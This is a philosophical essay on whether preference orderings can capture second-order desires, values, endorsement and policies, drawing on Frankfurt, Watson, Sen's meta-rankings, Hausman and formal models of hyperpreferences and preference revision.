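The philosopher David Velleman raised another problem, which Peeters also discusses. A depressed person may have no interest in changing her desires because she has no interest in anything. She meets the condition, but it would be odd to say her desires speak for her more than they did when she was well.

Rostbøll's remedy is to ask how the person came to be satisfied. One woman might lose interest in university after thinking about going, while another stops wanting to go because no university would admit her. Both could now rank all their options, and their own preferences, the same way. If the difference in their histories matters to whether they are free, a ranking of their current preferences can't capture that difference.

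### Desires with no place in the ranking

In his 2004 Stanford lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) rejects the view that every desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. He argues that a desire gives the person only the problem of what to do about it. If the person identifies with the desire, he gives its satisfaction some position, however low, in the order of his preferences and priorities, but if he "externalizes" it, he gives its satisfaction no position at all.

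Frankfurt imagines suddenly having a real desire to kill his son, whom he loves, and being horrified by it. He thinks it would be preposterous to say that he has a weak reason to kill his son and stronger reasons not to. On this picture, identification determines which desires count when the agent draws up the ordering. It is not itself an item in the ordering, or even a higher-order desire that competes with the others.

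A complete ordering must still rank killing his son somewhere, presumably very low, so by "no position" Frankfurt must mean that satisfying the murderous desire adds nothing in the option's favour. But someone who counted the desire as a very weak reason might rank the option in the same place, so the ranking doesn't show which desires the agent refused to count.

Watson had drawn almost the same distinction thirty years earlier. One man gives up sex because he thinks celibacy will be more fulfilling, though he sees some value in sex. Another thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no value in acting on them. Both rank abstinence above sex, but only the first thinks abstaining means losing something of value.

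A larger set of comparisons can reveal this difference. If abstinence no longer had any of the benefits each man expects from it, the celibate would rank sex higher, because its value to him would no longer be outweighed. The other man would have no such reason to rank it higher. We could also offer both men a tranquilliser that removes their sexual desire. Watson points out that the discomfort of an unwanted desire can give a person a reason to get rid of it, and that a pill or a cold shower would do this as well as satisfying it. The second man should therefore welcome the pill. The celibate may hesitate, because he may think that losing the appetite would itself be a loss.

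If an ordering's domain includes the right hypothetical cases, it can often show that an agent has excluded a desire. But it still leaves out the desire's effect on what the agent does. Frankfurt allows that such a desire may prove irresistible, in which case it rules the agent like a tyrant, without authority. By an order of preferences, he means the one the agent sets up for deliberate choice, not the total ranking that economists use to predict behaviour.

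Velleman doubted that excluding desires in this way is healthy. He pointed to Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. In Velleman's reading, which Peeters sets out, the man became ill because he tried to disown the hatred, much as Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas people can disown a desire and remain fully aware of it. His reply answers the comparison with repression, but it doesn't show that disowning a desire does people any good.

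### Values, endorsements and policies

Watson himself separated valuing from desiring. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her beliefs, leads her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. She acts freely when her values determine what she does, and unfreely when other motives prevent this.

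Watson contrasted his view with decision theory. In a picture he associated with David Hume, reason calculates probabilities and expected desirabilities from whatever initial values the agent has. In Plato's picture, reason also determines what is valuable. Watson needed only the part of Plato's picture in which judging something good is itself a source of motivation, independent of appetite.

This adds a second ranking of the same options. As before, S is smoking and A is abstaining. For a smoker who thinks abstaining is better but gives in, S ≺ A when the options are ranked by how much worth she sees in them, and A ≺ S when they are ranked by how strongly they move her. Both rankings are of the options, not of her preferences, so what looked like a conflict between preferences of different orders is a conflict between two first-order rankings. Watson thought that the two rankings coincide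 in God, whose judgement is his only source of motivation, and that animals have appetites but no values. One ranking would be enough to describe either, but human beings need two because their values and motives only partly overlap.

Research on addiction gives some support to the idea that a person's desires can persistently conflict with their judgment. Burdman, in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, argues that addictive desires are unusual mainly because they persist when the agent judges against them. By contrast, a man who comes to think hunting is wrong may gradually stop wanting to hunt. Burdman discusses a batch of contaminated cocaine that killed 24 people in Buenos Aires in 2022. Three survivors left hospital, used what remained of the same batch, and were back in hospital the next day. Burdman acknowledges that nobody knows what they were thinking and that they may have misjudged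 the risk. If they did understand it, they wanted something they had overwhelming reason to avoid.

The main weakness of Watson's account is that valuing is hard to define. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that, in a cool and honest moment, she would describe as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have anything so tidy. He also distinguishes values from attitudes that come only from upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce that persists in someone who sees no justification for staying married. Watson later acknowledged that people can freely do something because it is fun or thrilling, without thinking it best. Someone who stays late at a party, knowing that going home would be wiser, need not be in conflict with herself.

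In 1989, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a simpler definition, that valuing something is desiring to desire it. This would reconcile Watson's view with Frankfurt's. It requires no new kind of attitude, only desires about other desires. It also gives a reason to stop at the second order, because a third-order desire would then be a desire to value something. People do have such desires, as when someone who doesn't value opera wishes she did.

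However, Lewis's definition seems to imply that Frankfurt's physician values taking the drug, since he wants to desire it. A defender could reply that the physician wants the craving only as a means to understanding his patients, and that the definition should cover only desires that people want to have for their own sake. Even so, the definition doesn't answer Watson's objection, because if a desire to desire something is just another competing desire, calling it a value doesn't give it authority.

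In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a reflective person cannot treat a desire as a reason merely because she has it. She has to ask whether to act on it, and it becomes a reason only if she endorses it. She decides whether to endorse it in light of her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being someone's friend or a member of a profession. A doctor who wants to gossip about a patient may find that she cannot endorse the desire and still think of herself as a good doctor.

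Reflection could go on to question the identity too. Korsgaard argues that this questioning ends with our identity as human beings who need reasons to act, because nobody who acts for reasons can give that identity up. Many philosophers dispute this last step. But her account explains why endorsement is not simply another desire. Endorsement settles what to do, which a person still has to decide after she has listed everything she wants.

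Bratman thought that authority comes from planning. Besides desires, people have intentions and general policies, including policies about how to treat their own desires. A man might have a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge when he deliberates. Bratman calls this a self-governing policy. In his view, such policies speak for the agent because they help organise his life over time. He can rely on them in making other plans, and they connect his present actions with his past and future ones.

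This answers the contenders objection better than decisiveness does, because a policy has a role that ordinary desires lack. The man can consistently feel a strong desire for revenge and a weak desire for peace, but he can't sensibly have one policy of counting revenge as a reason and another of ignoring it. The account is less convincing for people who act spontaneously, or who keep to a policy they have come to hate. Bratman tried to handle the second case by requiring that the agent be satisfied with the policy, in roughly Frankfurt's sense. But the policy still plays a part in the agent's deliberation, which satisfaction alone does not.

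### Self-control without second-order desires

Alfred Mele, a philosopher who works on weakness of will, argued in 1992 that people can exercise self-control, or fail to, without any relevant higher-order desire. On his view, competing first-order desires are enough. This challenges the idea that self-control is good evidence for the authority of higher-order desires, which might seem plausible because people often describe self-control as mastering their desires.

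Suppose a student has a strong urge to watch a film, but she also wants to finish an essay and judges that finishing it is better. She pictures how relieved she will be when she hands the essay in, and keeps writing. She can do this without having any desire about those two desires. If she gives in and watches the film, she fails at self-control, again without acting against a second-order desire.

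The student may well wish that the film tempted her less, but she could form that wish because being less tempted would help her finish the essay. The example therefore fits Watson's view that judgements about actions come first and wishes about desires follow. It also means we cannot infer a second-order preference from the fact that someone resists temptation.

Mele did not think that higher-order desires amount to decisive evaluative judgements, but he raised the possibility of a decision theory in which higher-order preferences override competing lower-order ones. The philosopher Donald Bruckner pointed out in 2011 that these ideas are hard to combine. If a higher-order preference need not express the agent's considered judgement, it is unclear why it should override a lower-order one.

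### What Kara should do with her money

Bruckner's argument concerns instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to one's ends. He assumes that preferring X to Y gives a person a reason to pursue X, and asks how a second-order preference, a preference about that preference, affects what she ought to do.

One answer is that the second-order preference overrides the first-order one. Bruckner tests this with the example of Kara, who prefers to prefer spending now to saving now. To fill in the example, suppose she actually prefers saving, and her wish to prefer spending comes from envying her carefree friends. If second-order preferences always overrode first-order ones, Kara ought to spend her money even if that wish were weak and her preference for saving strong, which seems wrong.

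The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested to Bruckner that Kara's second-order preference is only provisional, and that she may not have it once she has considered everything. Bruckner agreed that the preference carries little weight, but he argued that this is because she has only a second-order preference, not a fully reflective judgement about which first-order preference to have. In the usual cases of weakness of will, such as the unwilling addict's, the agent has both, so it is easy to credit the preference with authority that belongs to the judgement.

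A more modest answer is that second-order preferences give an agent additional reasons, which can be outweighed. On this view, Kara's wish gives her some extra reason to spend, and someone who prefers saving and is glad of it has more reason to save than someone who simply prefers saving. Bruckner rejects this too, because Kara wishes to prefer spending, and she could spend all her money and still prefer saving.

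In Bruckner's view, a second-order preference gives the agent reasons only for actions that change or maintain her first-order preferences. If Kara would like to prefer spending, she has some reason to be around people who enjoy it, or to see a therapist about her anxiety over money. She has to weigh these reasons against everything else she wants, including the savings she might lose if the therapy works. Bruckner therefore puts her second-order preference into the same ordering as her preferences about money and careers, and gives it no special rank.

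This argument depends on what we mean by preference. If preferences are comparative judgements, Kara can spend while still preferring to save. But if they are total evaluations that settle choice, as Hausman holds, she cannot freely spend her money without preferring to spend it, at least at that moment. Spending would then fulfil her wish. The same is true of second-order volitions. When the unwilling addict's desire to abstain moves him to abstain, he satisfies his volition by abstaining and doesn't need to change his preferences any further.

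Bruckner's restriction also excludes less than it may seem to. Many ordinary actions help maintain the preferences behind them. Each cigarette makes it a little harder to stop preferring cigarettes, so a smoker's wish to prefer abstaining gives her a reason to refuse each one. The strength of that reason depends on how much one cigarette affects her later preferences. A second-order preference may therefore matter a good deal in choices about habits and hardly at all in one-time choices.

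Even with these qualifications, Bruckner makes a good case that Kara's wish has no special authority. If the wish were much stronger than her desire to save, it might give her an excellent reason to see the therapist, but only in the way that a strong desire to learn Italian would give her a reason to see a tutor.

### What would be left to add

If Bruckner is right, Kara's second-order preference needs only an ordinary ranking with a larger domain. The same is true of Lewis's definition of valuing, except that it uses desires rather than comparisons. The other accounts appeal to things that are not obviously rankings, and some of these are harder to turn into rankings than others.

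Watson's values form a ranking, but we cannot merge it with the ranking by motivational strength, because the smoker would then strictly prefer both smoking to abstaining and abstaining to smoking. We could keep only the ranking by worth and treat her cravings as facts she has beliefs about. She ranks abstaining higher and believes she will smoke if there are cigarettes in the house, so she throws them out. This works well when she plans ahead, but to predict what she will do when someone offers her a cigarette, we also need to know how strongly she is drawn to it.

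Endorsement, in Korsgaard's sense, is a judgment about a single desire, while a ranking only compares desires. We could rank all of a woman's motives by how much she approves of them without learning whether she endorses any, since she might be ashamed of them all and find some less shameful than others. It would help to add a fixed point by asking whether she would rather have each motive or no motive of that kind. But the physician would rather have a craving for the drug than not, and he still refuses to treat it as a reason to take the drug. To represent endorsement, the ranking would have to include propositions about which desires the person treats as reasons.

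The same method can represent Bratman's policies. Suppose two people think that a life centred on work and a life centred on family would be equally good. One adopts a policy of putting family first, and the other has not made up his mind. They rank the two lives the same way, yet they will deliberate differently about a job that requires constant travel. If we count keeping to a policy as a feature of the options, the first person ranks declining the job and keeping to her policy above accepting the job and breaching it. The second person has no policy to keep or breach. A larger ordering that includes these options, together with each person's beliefs about which policies they have, can describe both people.

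The ordering still cannot give the policy its authority. The undecided man might prefer having a policy of putting family first to not having one, yet never adopt it. Suppose we put the proposition "my considered judgements govern what I do" at the top of a smoker's ordering. She can want this more than anything else and still smoke against her judgement, and the proposition's high rank is then only another fact about what she wants. Anyone who says that her judgement speaks for her and her craving does not is relying on the different roles the two play in her life, and has to defend that claim without appealing to their positions in the ranking.

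## Whether one ordering can do several jobs, and how to rank whole orderings

In a 1977 essay about "rational fools", Sen wrote that economists expected a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually chose. He doubted that one ordering could do all of this. Someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", he wrote, even if she is perfectly consistent.

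Bonnie's case shows the problem. She stays in to babysit because she promised to, although going out with her friends would suit her interests better. Babysitting adds something to her welfare, because she is fond of the child's parents and glad that they get an evening off, but she still expects a worse evening than she would have with her friends. So going out ranks higher by her interests and her welfare, while babysitting ranks higher by her view of what she ought to do and by her choice. An economist who sees her babysitting can correctly rank it first as her choice, but would be wrong to conclude that it leaves her better off.

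Sen thought that revealed preference theory made this mistake easy to miss. If preferring an option just means choosing it, and utility only puts that ranking into numbers, then every consistent person maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. The only exception is a person who chooses inconsistently, and even then an economist may say that her tastes have changed. Because these definitions fit altruists as well as egoists, they can't support any conclusion about selfishness or welfare.

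### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, as when hearing about torture makes someone feel ill. Commitment is different. Someone who feels no worse for hearing about the torture, but thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, acts from commitment. Sympathy is in one sense self-interested, since a person who suffers from other people's pain can make herself feel better by relieving it. A committed person chooses an act that she expects to leave her worse off than some other act open to her. (The expectation matters. Someone who ends up worse off because she misjudged the consequences has only made a mistake.)

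Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells his friend to choose, and the friend takes the large apple. The boy complains that this is unfair. When his friend asks which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The friend replies that the boy has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleased him, he would have lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to fairness or good manners, while still wanting the large one.

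A committed act can also be the best one for the person's own welfare. A man who returns a lost wallet may know that keeping it would make him miserable with guilt, so returning it is best for him. Sen therefore offered a broader definition of commitment, which covers people who would have done the same thing even if it were not best for their own welfare. The man meets this definition if he would still return the wallet after taking a pill that prevented guilt. Sen conceded that this is hard to check, even in one's own case, because people often don't know what they would do in other circumstances.

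He also conceded that commitment probably makes little difference to most shopping, but he expected it to matter more for public goods, voting and work. If a town charges residents for a new park according to the benefit they report, each resident gains by understating the benefit, and the town may abandon a park that is worth its cost. Economists had devised payment schemes that make it in residents' interest to report honestly, but Sen doubted that people lie whenever they would gain from it. Many people also vote in large elections, although a single vote has almost no chance of changing the result. And employers cannot supervise every task closely enough to make effort worthwhile for a purely selfish worker.

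These observations make universal selfishness implausible, but they are weaker evidence for commitment. A voter may enjoy the ritual, and a worker may fear her colleagues' disapproval. Both would then be serving their own welfare in ways that a model limited to money and leisure leaves out.

### A ranking of rankings

One response to Sen's complaint is to give each person two orderings. The economist John Harsanyi had already distinguished "subjective" preferences, which guide a person's everyday choices, from "ethical" preferences, which express what she would want if she considered everyone impartially. Sen thought this was an improvement but not enough, because intermediate groups such as families, friends, neighbourhoods and classes also have claims on a person. Someone who strikes out of loyalty to her fellow workers may be acting neither for herself nor for everyone.

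He proposed ranking whole orderings instead, and called the result a meta-ranking. The things a person might do can be ordered in different ways. One ordering represents her welfare, another her interests apart from any sympathy, and a third the choices she makes. On one moral view, some other ordering might be best, the one she acts on next best, and the one representing her interests apart from sympathy worst. A meta-ranking conveys more than the top moral ordering alone, because it also shows which of the less-than-ideal orderings are better than others.

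Meta-rankings can be moral, but Sen thought they could also express a political ideology or a person's regrets about her own tastes, such as wishing that she liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. He did not expect them to be complete. Someone may be sure that a kind ordering is better than a cruel one but have no idea how to compare two kind ones.

The smoker's second-order preference, (A ≺ S) ≺ (S ≺ A), is a meta-ranking, because only two strict orderings of smoking (S) and abstaining (A) exist. With a third option, a wish about one pair no longer settles which ordering she would like to have. If she can also chew gum (G), three of the six strict orderings put abstaining above smoking (AGS, ASG and GAS, from best to worst). Her wish to prefer abstaining to smoking favours these over the other three, but leaves open whether she would like gum to be her favourite.

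### A dilemma that other preferences would solve

Sen's best argument for ranking orderings comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each pursue their own preferences both do badly. Suppose Ann and Ben must each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. These numbers measure how well each does by their actual preferences.

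Ann reasons that if Ben cooperates, she gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and that if he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her in both cases. Ben reasons in the same way, so they both defect and get 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, compared the preferences that create this dilemma with two alternatives. Ann's actual ordering of the outcomes, from best to worst, is:

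- she alone defects (4)
- both cooperate (3)
- both defect (1)
- she alone cooperates (0)

Under "assurance" preferences, she would swap the top two, so that if Ben cooperated, she would rather cooperate than exploit him. She would then cooperate if she expected Ben to, and defect otherwise. Under "other-regarding" preferences, she would also swap the bottom two, so she would cooperate whatever she expected Ben to do.

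Now suppose Ann and Ben keep their actual preferences but both act as if they had other-regarding ones. Both cooperate, and each gets 3 instead of 1, measured by their actual preferences. Sen had made the general point a year earlier that people can escape such traps if they "behave as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" from their own (quoted in Silva-Leander, *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, 2011).

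Acting on assurance preferences also works, but only with enough trust. Suppose Ann acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 4 to her and defecting alone were worth 3, with mutual defection still worth 1 and cooperating alone still worth 0. If she thinks Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. She cooperates only if *p* is more than 1/2.

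The benefit also depends on what the other player does. The table gives Ann's payoff, measured by her actual preferences, for each combination of orderings that she and Ben might act on. It assumes each player knows which ordering the other is acting on.

| Ann acts on | Ben acts on dilemma preferences | Ben acts on assurance preferences | Ben acts on other-regarding preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
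| Dilemma preferences | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Assurance preferences | 1 | 3 with mutual trust, otherwise 1 | 3 |
| Other-regarding preferences | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Sen ranked the other-regarding ordering morally above the assurance ordering, and both above the one that creates the dilemma. But acting on the other-regarding ordering leaves a person open to exploitation. If Ann knows that Ben will act on it, she does best by acting on her actual preferences and taking the 4. Assurance preferences protect the people who act on them, because if both do so and trust each other, neither can gain by switching to another ordering. Sen's example shows that two people can do better by their own preferences if both act on different ones, but not that Ann has a selfish reason to change by herself.

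Acting as if one had other preferences is also odd. Defecting still gives Ann more by her actual preferences, whatever Ben does. If she cooperates anyway, her reason is not in the ordering that the numbers represent. If instead she has come to prefer cooperating, the numbers no longer represent her preferences, and she does better only by an ordering she used to have. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, takes up the second possibility, that a rational agent might alter her own preferences. Sen was more interested in the first, because he thought that people act on rules and loyalties without making them part of what they want.

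### Hausman's reply

In a 2005 article responding to Sen, Hausman agreed that people have many kinds of motive and that what they choose can differ from what is best for them. But he objected to Sen's view that economists should recognise several notions of preference. He argued that if preferences are total rankings, they already include commitment, so Bonnie chooses against her inclinations but not against her preferences.

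The same reply applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If the numbers represent total rankings, a player who would rather cooperate with a cooperator is not playing a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation should have a higher number for her than defecting while the other player cooperates. Sen's story makes sense only if the numbers represent something narrower, such as money or years in prison. His result then becomes that two people whose total rankings give weight to fairness may each end up with more money than two people who care only about money. This version loses nothing of practical importance, and it doesn't require anyone to act as if they had different preferences.

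Sen did not think that every case could be handled like this. In a later example, a man in the window seat of a plane is enjoying the sun with his blind up. His neighbour asks him to pull it down so that she can see her screen and play a computer game. He thinks the game is a waste of time and has no wish to promote it, but he pulls down the blind. Sen holds that the man lets someone else pursue her goals without adopting them himself.

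The philosopher Philip Pettit found this puzzling. He accepted that people modify their goals to take account of others, but he doubted that anyone could act intentionally on a goal that was in no sense her own. On his view, the man in the window seat has acquired a goal of being considerate or avoiding unpleasantness, and he pulls down the blind to achieve it. This seems partly right, because we can always describe a goal that fits what someone did on purpose. But that description may get the man's reasoning wrong, since he may have thought only that it was his neighbour's business how she spent the flight.

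On Hausman's definition, the man ranks pulling down the blind above leaving it up, given everything that influences him, whether he adopts a new goal or simply defers to his neighbour. Sen's examples are therefore not counterexamples to the choice version of the sufficiency principle, on which an agent's ordering and beliefs determine what she does.

This makes the welfare version less plausible, since a ranking that takes Bonnie's promise into account is a poor guide to how good her evening will be. Hausman accepts this, and so would Sen. The rationality version is harder to assess. A committed person can meet the formal conditions by having a complete and transitive ordering, but Sen's fool meets them too. Anyone who agrees with Sen that the fool is missing something will want rationality to require more than those conditions.

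As for the identity version, suppose that Bonnie's friend Clare also ranks babysitting above going out, but because she loves looking after the child. The two women have the same total ranking of the two options and make the same choice. If the parents cancel, though, Bonnie will be relieved and Clare disappointed. We could record this difference by adding options, such as going out after the parents have released the babysitter from her promise, but we couldn't work out from the original ranking which ones to add. Hausman thinks economists should study how people arrive at their total rankings, and he would place the difference between Bonnie and Clare there.

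So the dispute is partly about words. Sen wants several orderings to keep different kinds of consideration apart, while Hausman wants a single ordering and a separate theory of the considerations behind it. Hausman's usage is clearer and fits the way economists predict behaviour. But a meta-ranking is just as useful under his usage, because a person can still ask whether her total ranking is the one she would like to have.

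### How a preference about preferences might show

An economist may object that if a smoker's total ranking already predicts that she will smoke, her wish for a different ranking adds nothing to the prediction. Albert Hirschman, an economist who welcomed Frankfurt's and Sen's ideas, took this worry seriously in the 1980s. He argued that if people's preferences about their preferences always matched their ordinary preferences, the higher-order ones would merely reflect the ordinary ones. If the two always conflicted and people always acted on their ordinary preferences, we might doubt that the higher-order ones existed. He answered that higher-order preferences become visible when behaviour changes.

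A woman smokes for ten years, says throughout that she wishes she didn't want to, and then stops. If her tastes simply drifted, it is a coincidence that the change matched her wish. If she stopped because she thought about it and worked at it, the wish helps explain the timing and direction of the change. Her earlier ranking of smoking and abstaining could not explain either.

Hirschman used this to criticise economists who treat all changes in preference alike. Nobody argues about some changes, such as coming to prefer pears to apples, and he called these "wanton", a word he borrowed from Frankfurt. Others follow reflection and argument, often with other people. He suggested that a taste is almost by definition something we don't argue about, and that once we argue about it, with others or ourselves, it has become a value. He thought economists had neglected changes in values.

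The distinction matters for policy. An economist who takes preferences as fixed may recommend a charge on pollution, because it raises the cost of polluting and lets firms decide how much to cut. A law that forbids pollution above a certain level can also mark it as antisocial, and Hirschman thought such laws partly aim to change what people value. A charge might do less to change values, because it treats pollution as something a firm may buy.

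A change in behaviour is both too strict and too lenient a test for whether higher-order preferences exist. It is too strict because it misses the unwilling addict, who never manages to stop, even though his failed attempts are also behaviour and a contented addict would not make them. It is too lenient because a smoker may quit because she is pregnant or because cigarettes have doubled in price, without ever having wanted different preferences. Hirschman's evidence is therefore convincing only when we know something about the smoker's reasons as well as her choices.

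Silva-Leander aimed to infer what he calls meta-preferences from people's choices, without asking for their reasons. He gives each person two rankings of the same options. One reflects self-centred motives, including sympathy. The other, the person's meta-preferences, reflects reasoned motives, such as moral principles, that let people set aside their own circumstances. He defines meta-preferences as those that all members of a group share, while their self-centred preferences may differ.

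Once people have two kinds of motive, a choice of *x* over *y* no longer reveals which kind was responsible. Silva-Leander makes five assumptions about the probabilities:

- Coherence: someone who chooses *x* over *y* does not strictly prefer *y* by either ranking.
- Completeness: at least one of her rankings strictly favours *x*.
- Uncertainty: the two rankings are equally likely to favour *x*, since the choice gives no clue as to which one was responsible.
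- Anonymity: the probability that a choice had a self-centred motive is the same for everyone.
- Independence: one person's self-centred motives tell us nothing about another's.

Let *p* be the probability that the chooser's self-centred ranking favours *x*. By the uncertainty assumption, *p* is also the probability that her meta-preference favours *x*. If *q* is the probability that both do, then *p* + *p* − *q* = 1, because at least one of them must favour *x*. For example, if *q* is 0.2, *p* is 0.6.

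A single choice is thus weak evidence, but many choices can be strong evidence. Suppose ten members of a group all choose *x*. Since they share a meta-preference, it favours *x* for all of them or for none. If for none, all ten must have had self-centred motives. Since their motives are independent, the probability of this is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The probability that their shared meta-preference favours *x* is therefore at least 99.4%.

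The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that people's self-centred motives are independent. That assumption fails for ten children who all choose chocolate over turnips, because they have similar tongues and therefore similar tastes. Their agreement does not reveal a shared moral principle. Agreement is evidence of principle only where we have reason to expect people's interests to differ, as when rich and poor people support the same tax.

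Coherence causes more trouble for anyone interested in reflective conflict. If the smoker smokes when she could have abstained, the assumption implies that neither of her rankings strictly favours abstaining. It therefore excludes the conflicted smoker we wanted to describe, as well as Bonnie, whose self-centred ranking strictly favours going out. In Silva-Leander's illustration, someone with opposed rankings chooses both options, but nobody can smoke and abstain at the same moment. He allows that other rules are possible, and a different rule could let one ranking determine the choice. The choice would then tell us less about the other ranking.

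Silva-Leander draws on Sen's "preferences over preferences", but his meta-preferences rank options rather than orderings. In that respect they resemble Watson's values more than a meta-ranking. A smoker's private wish for different tastes also would not count as a meta-preference unless the rest of her group shared it.

### Counting disagreements between orderings

A full meta-ranking is hard to write down even for a small set of options. Three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 strict orderings, and those six orderings have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 strict rankings. Four options have 24 strict orderings, which have roughly 6 × 10²³ strict rankings. No one could hold a full meta-ranking in mind, and it would take a researcher a long time to elicit one by asking for comparisons one at a time.

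*Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) therefore derives a person's ranking of orderings, called a hyperpreference, from that person's ordering of the options. The basic idea is that people like an ordering less the more it disagrees with their own.

In one of their examples, a manager ranks three candidates for a job in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. A colleague who will have to work with whoever gets the job would have ranked them *b*, *c*, *a*. If every disagreement about a pair of candidates matters equally, she would have been less unhappy with the ordering *b*, *a*, *c*. Her own ordering puts *b* above *c*, *b* above *a*, and *c* above *a*. The manager's ordering reverses the last two of these comparisons, while *b*, *a*, *c* reverses only the last.

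The same method ranks all six orderings. The last column below shows the result if the colleague cares three times as much about the comparison between *b* and *c* as about either of the others.

| Ordering, best first | Pairs in dispute | Disagreements | Cost if *b* against *c* counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, *c*, *a* | none | 0 | 0 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* and *c* | 1 | 1 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* and *c* | 1 | 3 |
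| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* and *b*; *a* and *c* | 2 | 2 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* and *b*; *b* and *c* | 2 | 4 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | all three | 3 | 5 |

The colleague likes the manager's ordering less than *c*, *b*, *a* with equal weights, but more with the unequal weights. Two colleagues could therefore rank the candidates identically and still disagree about which of two other orderings is worse. In this model, an ordering of the options determines a ranking of orderings only once we add weights, which are further facts about the person.

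Nana Noumi and colleagues show that a rule for deriving hyperpreferences meets three axioms if and only if it gives each kind of disagreement on each pair a positive weight and ranks orderings by their total weight, lowest first. Independence requires a given disagreement to count the same regardless of what else is in dispute. Disagreement aversion requires a person to prefer one ordering to another if the second has all of the first's disagreements with her own ordering and at least one more. Symmetry requires that, when she finds two options equally good or cannot compare them, she dislike a strict ranking of them equally in either direction.

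The model also covers preferences that are incomplete or intransitive. For each pair of options, a person may prefer one, prefer the other, be indifferent, or be unable to compare them. With three pairs, this gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible patterns, and the model ranks them all. It can give one weight to a disagreement between preferring *a* to *b* and being indifferent, and another to a disagreement between preferring *a* to *b* and being unable to compare them. The Kemeny distance, an older measure, is the special case for complete and transitive orderings in which a reversal counts as 1 and a disagreement between a strict preference and a tie counts as 1/2.

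Under disagreement aversion, a person's second-order preferences rank her own ordering first, whatever the weights. Let *R* be her own ordering and *T* any other. *R* has no disagreements with itself, while *T* has at least one with *R*. The first set of disagreements is empty, so it is contained in the second, and by the axiom she prefers *R* to *T*.

This is reasonable for the colleague, because she is judging an ordering that someone else will put into effect. If the manager is going to hire by some ranking of the candidates, the colleague naturally wants it to be her own. Similarly, in another of the paper's examples, a parent whose child needs specialised medical care compares a government's priorities with his own. Both people are evaluating a decision rather than the state of their own minds.

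A smoker may instead wish she had other preferences. Suppose she ranks smoking above gum and gum above abstaining (SGA), but would most like to have the reverse ordering, AGS. The model still puts SGA first for her and AGS last, because AGS reverses every comparison in SGA. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because three disagreements count for more than none under any positive weights.

The model can represent her if it starts from AGS, the ordering she would like to have, and counts disagreements from there. Her actual ordering, SGA, then has three disagreements and comes last. GSA, on which gum is her favourite but she still prefers smoking to abstaining, has two, and GAS has one. This gives a sensible account of progress, since coming to prefer gum to cigarettes would take her one step closer to the preferences she wants, even before she prefers abstaining to smoking. But we had to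 supply the ideal ordering ourselves, because we can't tell from SGA that she disowns it.

Sen's moral ranking of the prisoner's dilemma preferences has the same structure. We can start from the other-regarding ordering that puts mutual cooperation first, defecting alone second, cooperating alone third and mutual defection last. The assurance ordering differs from it on one pair of outcomes, and the ordering that creates the dilemma differs on two. Counting these differences gives Sen's ranking, but only because we started from the ordering he considered morally best.

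Knowing a person's ideal ordering may not be enough to rank the others. A man who wants to give up drinking might think a half-hearted preference for abstaining would be worse than his present love of wine, because he would lose the pleasure and relapse anyway. His second choice would then be the ordering furthest from his ideal. Disagreement aversion rules this out, but Sen's meta-ranking allows it.

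### Ranking single comparisons

A person who wants to change her preferences may only need to rank the pairwise comparisons that make up her ordering, in the order she would give them up, rather than rank whole orderings. With ten options, she would have 45 comparisons to rank instead of 3,628,800 strict orderings.

This idea comes from the theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. When someone learns something that contradicts what she believes, she has to give up at least one old belief to stay consistent, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed that some beliefs are more "entrenched" than others, and that people should give up the less entrenched ones. Sven Ove Hansson and other philosophers later adapted belief revision to preferences. Transitivity is among the constraints that a revised set of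 preferences must meet in their work.

The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam provides a simple case. Suppose she hears so much about Amsterdam that she comes to prefer it to Cardiff. If she keeps her other preferences, she will have the cycle that the money pump exploits. She can break it in two ways:

- She gives up preferring Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her new ordering is Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok.
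- She gives up preferring Cardiff to Bangkok. Her new ordering is Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff.

Each new ordering differs from her old one on exactly two pairs, so counting disagreements doesn't help her choose, but ranking her comparisons does. If she is surer that Cardiff is better than Bangkok than that Bangkok is better than Amsterdam, she should keep Cardiff above Bangkok and put Amsterdam first.

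The model of hyperpreferences puts her present ordering above all others, but this approach does not. It assumes that she has already acquired a preference that doesn't fit with the rest, and describes how that change spreads to her other preferences. It does not explain why she would want the first change.

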